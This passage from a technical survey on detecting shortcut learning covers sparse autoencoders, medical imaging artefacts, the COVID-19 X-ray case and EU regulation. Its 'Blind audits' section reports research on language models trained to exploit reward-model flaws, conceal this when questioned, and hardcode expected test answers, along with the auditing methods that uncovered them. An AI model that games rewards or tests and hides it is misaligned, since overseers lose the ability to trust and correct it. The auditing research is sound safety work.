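*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes the score, under the name Spurious Correlation Removal, among eight measures for comparing more than 200 SAEs. Computing it requires only the SAE and stored activity, so again nobody reads the features. SAEs with the Matryoshka design scored best on it despite doing slightly worse on the usual measures of reconstruction. A developer who chose an SAE by how well it reconstructs the network's activity could therefore get one that mixes the shortcut with the intended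 feature.

### Features that are missing or misleading

The SAEs for Pythia-70M left between 1% and 15% of the variation in the network's activity unexplained. A shortcut in that unexplained part would have no feature on the list, so a person could not reject it.

SAEs are especially likely to miss rare concepts because they usually learn from general text. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites earlier work on a much larger SAE that had features for some neighbourhoods of San Francisco but not for coffee shops or street intersections. That work suggested that an SAE might need a billion features to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

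Muhamed and colleagues propose training the SAE further on text from the relevant field. For the biographies task, they used five examples to retrieve 8 million tokens of similar text. When they switched off gender features, worst-group accuracy was 12.5% higher with the specialised SAEs. A developer could retrieve such text without suspecting that the model relies on gender, since the five examples only have to represent the task. But Muhamed and colleagues used gender labels to choose which features to switch off, so they did not test whether a person would find the extra features suspicious.

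A feature can also have gaps. Because training rewards descriptions with few active features, an SAE may learn a feature for a general concept that doesn't activate on a specific case, because that case has its own feature. SAEBench measures this problem, known as feature absorption. For example, a feature for words that start with S might activate on only 95% of them, while the other 5% activate other features. A developer who switched off a feature for female pronouns might not realise that the classifier still received the same information from a different feature in some biographies.

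A reader may also misname a feature. Marks and colleagues named theirs using passages from a general text collection, not the biographies. A feature that mostly responds to hospitals in general text could do something else in a professor's biography. Even an accurate name does not show whether the feature is a shortcut or a suppressor.

### Unusual concepts in medical images

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) search the internal activity of medical models for concepts that look out of place. They build on the Reveal2Revise framework, which has four steps: find a possible shortcut, model how the network represents it, change the network so that it stops using the shortcut, and test the network again.

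The framework finds candidate shortcuts by looking for images that the network processes unusually, or for directions in the network's activity that differ from the rest. Model developers and medical experts then inspect these outliers. They might find a band-aid or a ruler in skin images, or a pacemaker in chest X-rays.

Suppose the experts identify a few images with band-aids. The framework uses them to find a direction $h$ in a layer's activity that represents band-aids, and gives every other image the score

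$$s_{\text{bias}}(x) = h^{\top}a(x),$$

where $a(x)$ is the layer's activity on that image. A person checks the images with the highest scores, corrects the labels, and the framework computes a better direction from the larger set. The developer thus obtains bias labels without inspecting the whole dataset. If 100 of 5,000 images contained a band-aid, a random batch of 200 would include only about four, while a good ranking would put most of them in the first 200. The method can then use LRP to trace the score back to the pixels and outline the band-aid.

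Pahde and colleagues applied this to skin images, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They report finding both planted and naturally occurring artefacts in all four and reducing their effects.

Like SpRAy, the search could miss a shortcut that affects nearly every image of a class. The directions it finds without labels are statistical groupings, and Pahde and colleagues point out that none of them has to correspond to the artefact, so someone must inspect them to find out. Some artefacts share a direction with something medically relevant. For example, a network might represent colours that indicate a dangerous lesion along the same direction as ordinary variation in skin tone, and removing one would damage the other.

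### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A network's design seems to affect how far it separates shortcuts from intended features. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another. In one dataset of skin images, a coloured calibration patch appeared in 47% of the benign training images and none of the malignant ones.

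They gave each neuron a score for how much it focuses on the patch. Let $b_{ij}$ mark the pixels that Grad-CAM highlights for neuron $i$ in image $j$, and let $m_j$ mark the pixels that belong to the patch. The score is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\sum b_{ij}\odot m_j}{\sum b_{ij}},$$

the average share of the highlighted area that lies on the patch. In a convolutional network called ResNet18, the scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Neurons with high scores consistently highlighted the patch and those with low scores the lesion, while neurons in the middle switched between them from image to image.

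When Le and colleagues switched off the neurons with scores above 0.7, accuracy on malignant images with an added patch rose only from 37% to 40%. It reached 56% when they also retrained the last layer on balanced data, compared with 51% for retraining alone. The mixed neurons presumably still passed on information about the patch. Neurons that clearly responded only to the shortcut were harder to find in the vision transformers, so switching off individual neurons is even less promising there.

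The score requires an outline of the patch in every image, so it cannot find an unknown shortcut. The study looked at neurons, and SAE features might separate the two kinds of information better. Still, the study suggests that a method that works on a convolutional network should be tested again before anyone relies on it for a transformer.

### When the shortcut is not among the listed concepts

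A list of familiar concepts could still help expose a shortcut that isn't on the list. If a face classifier relies on a coloured block in the corner, hair and glasses should matter less to it than they would to a normal classifier. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether concept methods detect this change. They trained eleven classifiers, adding a block to 0%, 10%, and so on up to 100% of the training images, with a different colour for each class.

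They then measured the average importance of 26 concepts on celebrity faces and 103 on photographs of everyday scenes. The block was not among them. To measure how much each classifier had come to depend on the block, they subtracted its accuracy on images with blocks at the training rate from its accuracy on clean images. This gap becomes more negative as reliance grows, so the importance of the real concepts should fall along with it, giving a positive correlation:

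| Method | Everyday scenes | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | −0.42 | 0.27 |
| PCBM with ResNet-18 | −0.28 | −0.84 |
| PCBM with CLIP | −0.62 | 0.71 |
| PCBM with SigLIP | −0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hide and Seek | 0.82 | 0.85 |

PCBM trains a readable model on concept scores to imitate the classifier, then uses that model's weights as explanations. Its three versions get the concept scores from different networks. With ResNet-18, the weights for celebrity faces became very large at the 100% rate, where the classifier's accuracy on clean images had collapsed. A developer could have mistaken these large weights for strong reliance on real concepts. TCAV, which uses the classifier's internal activity, showed no significant relationship on either dataset.

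Hide and Seek was the only method with the right sign on both. It uses a separate vision-language model to find the region of an image that contains a concept, hides that region and records how much the classifier's output changes. It does not use the classifier's internal activity, so its success is better evidence for intervention tests than for inspecting internal features. It also cannot test concepts that have no location, such as lighting. The experiment compared eleven classifiers, whereas a developer usually has only one.

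### Blind audits for a hidden objective

The closest thing to a test of discovery without a hint comes from language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a chatbot to exploit flaws in a reward model, a system that imitates human judges by scoring the chatbot's answers during training. They invented 52 flaws, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, and trained the chatbot on documents describing them. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the flaws, and it began to exploit the other five too. Further training made it unlikely to reveal this when asked. Like a shortcut, the learned behaviour earned a high score in training without being what users want.

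Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this:

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data, SAEs | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Model, training data, SAEs | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Model and training data, no SAEs | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Over 70 | No |

Finding the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the pretraining texts that the first three teams received, was the key step. A researcher on Team 1 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and checked which SAE features activated. One feature concerned biases in reward models, and the training passages that activated it included the invented documents. Team 3 forced the model to begin its answers with phrases such as "I should remember not to mention", noticed references to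 reward models in the rest of the answers, and could then search the data for that term.

This is evidence that people can use SAE features to find something they were not looking for. But the times in the table are weak evidence of how much the SAEs helped. The organisers split one team into Teams 1 and 2 after that researcher had solved the problem in 90 minutes, so the fast result determined who was on Team 1. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues later found that an ordinary search for texts similar in meaning to the successful sentence also retrieved the documents, although the SAEs did better for some other sentences.

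The training data was probably more important. It contained explicit descriptions of the flaws, and few real datasets would contain such descriptions of a shortcut. For example, X-rays of pneumonia patients may share a particular tag, but no one writes that correlation on the images. The teams also had instructions to look for concerning behaviour, and none received a normal model, so the audit could not measure false alarms.

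In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a version of the model for others to test (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues followed in February 2026 with a larger successor, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and replaced the human teams with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

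The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with conversation alone. The best tools used another language model to write many varied prompts and collect the answers, which raised the rate to 51.6–58.0%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

SAEs did help in some cases. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and on one of these models the agent succeeded once in 16 attempts without SAEs and eight times with them. Several other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes. Another behaviour, writing code that contained the expected test answers instead of solving the problem, more closely resembles a shortcut. The SAE showed a relevant clue, features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

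AuditBench's SAE tool listed features that were active on 50 general prompts. SHIFT lists only features that affect a particular classifier's decisions, so its list is much shorter and more relevant. AuditBench's poor results suggest that it is hard to get from a relevant feature to the right hypothesis when nobody knows which decision to explain, so they do not show that SHIFT would fail.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

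Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, because training on a narrow set of examples can leave clear traces in a model's activity. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that no one had deliberately planted. In one case, the language model Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program, and in 26 of 30 answers it gave the wrong range for a function with parameters called "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30 answers, so it had relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

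They collected many such edits, only some of which changed the behaviour. Another AI model then read the original conversation and estimated whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. Access to SAE features did not improve its estimates, nor did access to two newer tools that describe internal activity in words. This held for two target models and for estimates by models from three companies.

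The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever stated that one caused the other. With one of the newer tools, they said so explicitly for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. The test does not show whether SAEs could suggest a cause that nobody had thought of, because the proposed edit already named the candidate. To find candidates, the researchers also used an AI agent that read the model's answers, proposed causes and tested them by editing the prompt. Each investigation cost $1 to $2 and did not require inspecting the model's internal activity.

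## What explanations can contribute to a deployment decision

A developer who has searched a model's heatmaps, columns or internal features for shortcuts eventually has to decide whether to deploy it. If the search found nothing, the argument for going ahead usually runs like this:

1. The explanations are faithful to what the model computes.
2. If the model relies on a shortcut, some of the inspected inputs contain it.
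3. A reader would recognise the shortcut in the explanations of those inputs.
4. The readers saw nothing suspicious.
5. Therefore, the model relies on the intended features.

Zhou and colleagues call the practice behind this argument the "train-and-interpret" pipeline and write that it is widespread in medical diagnosis. For example, in *COVID-Net*, Wang, Lin and Wong (2020) presented a network for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays and used an explanation method to check that the network based its decisions on relevant parts of the image.

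Whether an explanation is faithful depends on the method, the model and the kind of cue. The best method for finding planted words differed between BERT and the LSTM, and heatmaps often highlight a conspicuous mark whether or not the network has learned to use it. A method's success on one model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

Asking doctors whether a heatmap looks right doesn't show whether it accurately reflects what the network uses because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, a network and a doctor can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons. Deleting the highlighted parts of the image can also mislead. If either of two marks is enough for the network to diagnose pneumonia, deleting one doesn't change the diagnosis, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it.

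Even a perfectly faithful heatmap is no help if the image doesn't contain the cue. Delzer and Bender give this as a reason why looking at individual heatmaps cannot show that a network consistently avoids shortcuts. As an illustration, suppose that 1% of inputs contain the cue and the developer inspects 100 at random. The chance of missing it entirely is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%.$$

If a cue appears in 1% of inputs, a reader needs to check explanations for about 299 randomly sampled inputs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. That assumes the reader notices the cue every time it appears. If they notice it only half the time, they need about 598.

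Shortcuts are often hard to recognise. In the blinded study of dog-breed classifiers, participants who had not been told about the planted signals never conclusively rejected the models that relied on them. Some cues are hard for anyone to see, and others lie in regions of the image that a doctor would expect a good model to use.

Whether an explanation raises concern also depends on how readily the reader becomes suspicious. In the loan study, a more complicated display made people perceive less bias in the same model. In medicine, a heatmap can match expert opinion even when the data is biased. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a case in which Bassi and Attux's heatmaps highlighted areas that radiologists considered important, but further experiments revealed a bias in the database.

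### Why a confirmed shortcut is stronger evidence

An argument for deploying a model has to cover every shortcut the model might have learned, including ones nobody has imagined. One example is enough to show that the model relies on a shortcut, and the developer can check it by erasing the suspected cue, such as a tag, and running the model again.

A suspicious heatmap that nobody has followed up lacks this advantage. As a second illustration, suppose that 30% of models have a shortcut, and that inspection raises suspicion about 60% of those models and 40% of the others. The probability that a model has a shortcut after a clean inspection is

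$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.4}{0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.12}{0.54} \approx 22\%.$$

A clean result lowers the probability that the model has learned a shortcut only from 30% to about 22%. A suspicious result raises it only to 39%, so by itself it isn't much more informative than a clean one.

Now suppose the developer follows up every suspicion with an intervention test that confirms all the real shortcuts and dismisses all the false alarms. If the test confirms a shortcut, the model certainly has one. If it confirms nothing, the probability of a shortcut is still about 15%, because the inspection misses 40% of the shortcut models, so the developer never tests them. To get below 5%, the inspection would have to catch about 88% of shortcut models, since the follow-up test is already perfect.

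### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

The best-known case in which researchers combined explanations with other tests comes from the first year of the pandemic. Several groups had reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks to find out what they relied on. (The journal version followed in 2021.)

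They first imitated the earlier groups' data. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that such "worst-case confounding" lets a system learn to recognise datasets instead of the disease.

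The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the first dataset also produced a large drop, although the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region. DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations, but simpler models generalised no better, and the drop remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it.

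The researchers then used heatmaps to look for the causes. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left and right markers, arrows drawn on the images, the edges of the picture, and the outline of the heart. The team also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but they also added or removed markers and altered the borders. The classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the other class. This alone doesn't show that the markers mattered, because the lungs had changed too.

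The intervention tests are better evidence. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the predictions moved in the expected directions, and by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone area to the top border of an image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. Few people would have thought to test shoulder position without first seeing it in a heatmap.

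The drop in performance at other hospitals revealed the problem before the heatmaps did. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*, the team saw the drop on new datasets and then set out to identify the shortcuts. The heatmaps suggested what those shortcuts might be, and the edited images confirmed some of them.

Testing at other hospitals would not have been enough either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, so a classifier could use these as shortcuts and still perform well elsewhere. They conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. That is plausible but goes a little beyond the evidence, because the COVID-19 classifiers may not have used a patient's sex even if a network can detect it.

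COVID-Net's training data had a similar weakness. Only 358 of its 13,975 images showed COVID-19, and all the images without pneumonia came from a collection that supplied no COVID-19 images. Imaging Technology News later listed COVID-Net among the faulty models and reported evidence that several hospitals had deployed it, though possibly only for research. Wang and colleagues had written that it was not ready for production. Their explanation audit could not rule out shortcuts created by how they had assembled the data.

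### Using explanations before deployment

The evidence favours starting with a trial run. The developer plants several kinds of shortcut in copies of the training data, such as a small tag, a blur and a change in hue, and trains some models with them and some without. The people who will review the real model then inspect these models without knowing which ones were trained with shortcuts. This gives the developer estimates of the two rates for which the second illustration uses invented values. Zhou and colleagues likewise recommend testing attribution methods on planted cues before using them in deployment.

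A small trial gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers detect shortcuts. If they catch 12 of 20 shortcut models, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate is about 36% to 81%. Real shortcuts may also be harder to notice than planted ones, so the result should be treated as an optimistic estimate, and a team that can't find the planted tags should not expect to find subtler shortcuts.

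When the team moves on to the real model, explanations are useful mainly for identifying possible shortcuts. It makes sense to group explanations across the whole dataset and to look at images from every hospital and scanner, as well as a random sample. Explanations can be manipulated, so a hospital that buys a model should not rely only on the developer's.

The developer should follow up each serious suspicion with an intervention test that includes a control, like DeGrave and colleagues' random patches. If removing a cue has no effect, the developer should also remove it together with other cues that carry the same information.

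External data should come from places where the suspected correlations are unlikely to hold. DeGrave and colleagues also recommend collecting and processing the training images in the same way as the images the system will be used on, and predicting something more clinically relevant, such as the severity of the signs on the X-ray.

Some shortcuts will still go undetected before deployment. A classifier that relies on one may work for years and then fail when a hospital replaces its scanners or changes its markers. Monitoring therefore requires the true diagnoses for a sample of patients, with performance broken down by site, equipment and date, because a stable average can hide a sharp drop at one hospital.

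### Repairing the model

A developer who confirms a shortcut may want to repair the model instead of discarding it. Delzer and Bender's reproducibility study compared five ways of doing this:

- **Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR)** retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group.
- **Group DRO** gives more weight to the groups on which the network does worst.
- **P-ClArC** finds a direction in the network's internal activity that represents the shortcut and removes it.
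- **RR-ClArC** retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that direction.
- **CFKD** generates counterfactual images that flip the network's decision and asks an expert whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the image joins the training data with its original label.

The last three use explanation methods. All except CFKD need group labels, which record each image's class and whether it has the shortcut feature.

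The tests were deliberately hard. Eight of the nine datasets had only 1,000 images for training and validation, and their smallest groups each had eight training images and two validation images. The tasks included recognising smiles when a watermark's opacity was correlated with smiling, and recognising cancer in tissue slides whose colour depended on the hospital. The ninth dataset contained 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles and had a naturally occurring shortcut, since more mature follicles tended to be larger.

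Ordinary validation gave little warning. On one set of simple drawings, the uncorrected network reached 97.5% accuracy in validation but only 51.1% on a balanced test. Delzer and Bender therefore used average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies in the four groups. They repeated the repairs with labels from SpRAy, the method that groups heatmaps, but could do so for only five datasets. Averaging their results across datasets gives these figures:

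| Method | All nine datasets, true labels | Five datasets, true labels | Same five, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD (no group labels) | 84.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

Explanation-based methods did better on average, and CFKD performed best on six of the nine datasets. But CFKD made no difference on one version of the tissue slides, and Delzer and Bender could not work out why.

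The success of a repair can depend heavily on its labels, which the averages don't show. On the follicles, RR-ClArC raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true labels but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's. For one version of the smile task, SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the bold-watermark group, but only six belonged there. It produced no usable labels for the task in which gender was the shortcut for blond hair. Even the usable labels often required a lot of tuning and manual sorting by people who already knew what the shortcut was. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce them.

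SpRAy sometimes grouped images by a feature that nobody had been looking for. In the tissue slides, it picked out images with a black bar, which appeared only in healthy tissue, and in the hair task it often grouped faces by background colour. These features could be unknown shortcuts of the kind a developer wants to find, but the study did not test whether the networks relied on them.

CFKD's lead also needs some qualification. The experiments used a second network, trained on balanced data, in place of the human expert. The results therefore show how well CFKD works with a very good expert, and they may not hold for a busy pathologist. A developer who had such a network could also deploy it instead of using CFKD. Bender is one of CFKD's inventors. DFR was at a disadvantage because it usually had only 32 images to retrain on, and the network had already learned nearly all of them. Its largest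 gain, about ten percentage points, came on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group.

Choosing between repaired models was also unreliable, because when a group has only two validation images, getting one more right changes its accuracy by 50 percentage points. A developer who has found a shortcut may therefore gain more from collecting and labelling a few hundred exceptions to it than from trying another repair method. The developer should keep some of these exceptions for the final test.

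Such labels can be hard to obtain later. Rosen-Zvi, Kan-Tor and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on Bias in Biomedical AI*, analysed the abstracts of 4,514 publications in genomics and related fields and found that only 2.7% reported the ancestry or ethnicity of the people studied. The full papers may report more, but a developer who reuses such data may be unable to check performance by group.

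### The dispute over explanations in medicine

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using machine learning models in the clinic. *Uncertain-CAM*, which presents another COVID-19 classifier, also makes a moral case for explainability, and says explanations help researchers confirm that a model has no data leaks or unintended bias. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, a heatmap of a COVID-19 prototype highlighted the letter "R" that marks the patient's right side. The researchers could then think of reasons for the correlation, such as newer machines adding the letter more often.

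Others think explanations give false reassurance. In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients, and cautioned against requiring explanations for clinical models. They preferred thorough validation, internally and at other sites. Their concern about individual patients is supported by the later study of X-rays from NIH, Stanford and Hanoi, where a heatmap concentrated on the chest was a poor guide to whether a diagnosis was right.

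The two sides are partly talking about different uses of explanations. A developer with thousands of images can follow up a strange heatmap with tests. A doctor with one patient and one heatmap usually can't, and may find a wrong diagnosis more convincing because the highlighted area looks sensible. The COVID-19 study gives good reason to let developers use explanations to look for faults, but much less reason to show them to doctors as a safeguard, because it did not test that use.

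The study also does not show that explanations are indispensable. A careful radiologist might have suspected the markers without a heatmap, by comparing images from the two sources. But validation at other hospitals can miss shortcuts that work everywhere, so critics of explanations still need some way to identify possible shortcuts. The 2024 scoping review *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, by Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, found that most machine learning studies in medical imaging do not report or test for shortcut learning.

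### What regulators require

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe any capabilities the system has to help explain its output. The people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly and be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. For many high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, people affected by a significant decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in it.

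These rules are mostly meant to help people use a system or challenge its decisions. They do not prescribe heatmaps, SHAP or any other method, or set a test of faithfulness. The Act's other requirements are more relevant to shortcuts. Providers must examine their data for possible biases, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and monitor their systems after release.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, partly because technical standards were late. Parliament approved the changes in June and described them as simplification that kept the law's main provisions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, gave its final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*,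 considers the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU mainly gained time.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), as updated in October 2026, sets out the new timetable for the high-risk rules. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring. They take effect on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, where the 2024 law placed many medical devices. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management, so developers still lack most of the technical detail on how to comply.

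The EU's Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to show that a device is safe and performs as intended, and to verify and validate its software. It does not specifically require them to explain individual predictions. The European Commission proposed a reform in December 2025, and the Parliament's public health committee has since backed most of it with some additions, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Parliament has not finished work on the reform, so the rules for medical AI could change again before 2028.

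In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published guiding principles on transparency. The principles encourage manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. They are not binding, and the words "when available" allow for models whose logic nobody can explain.
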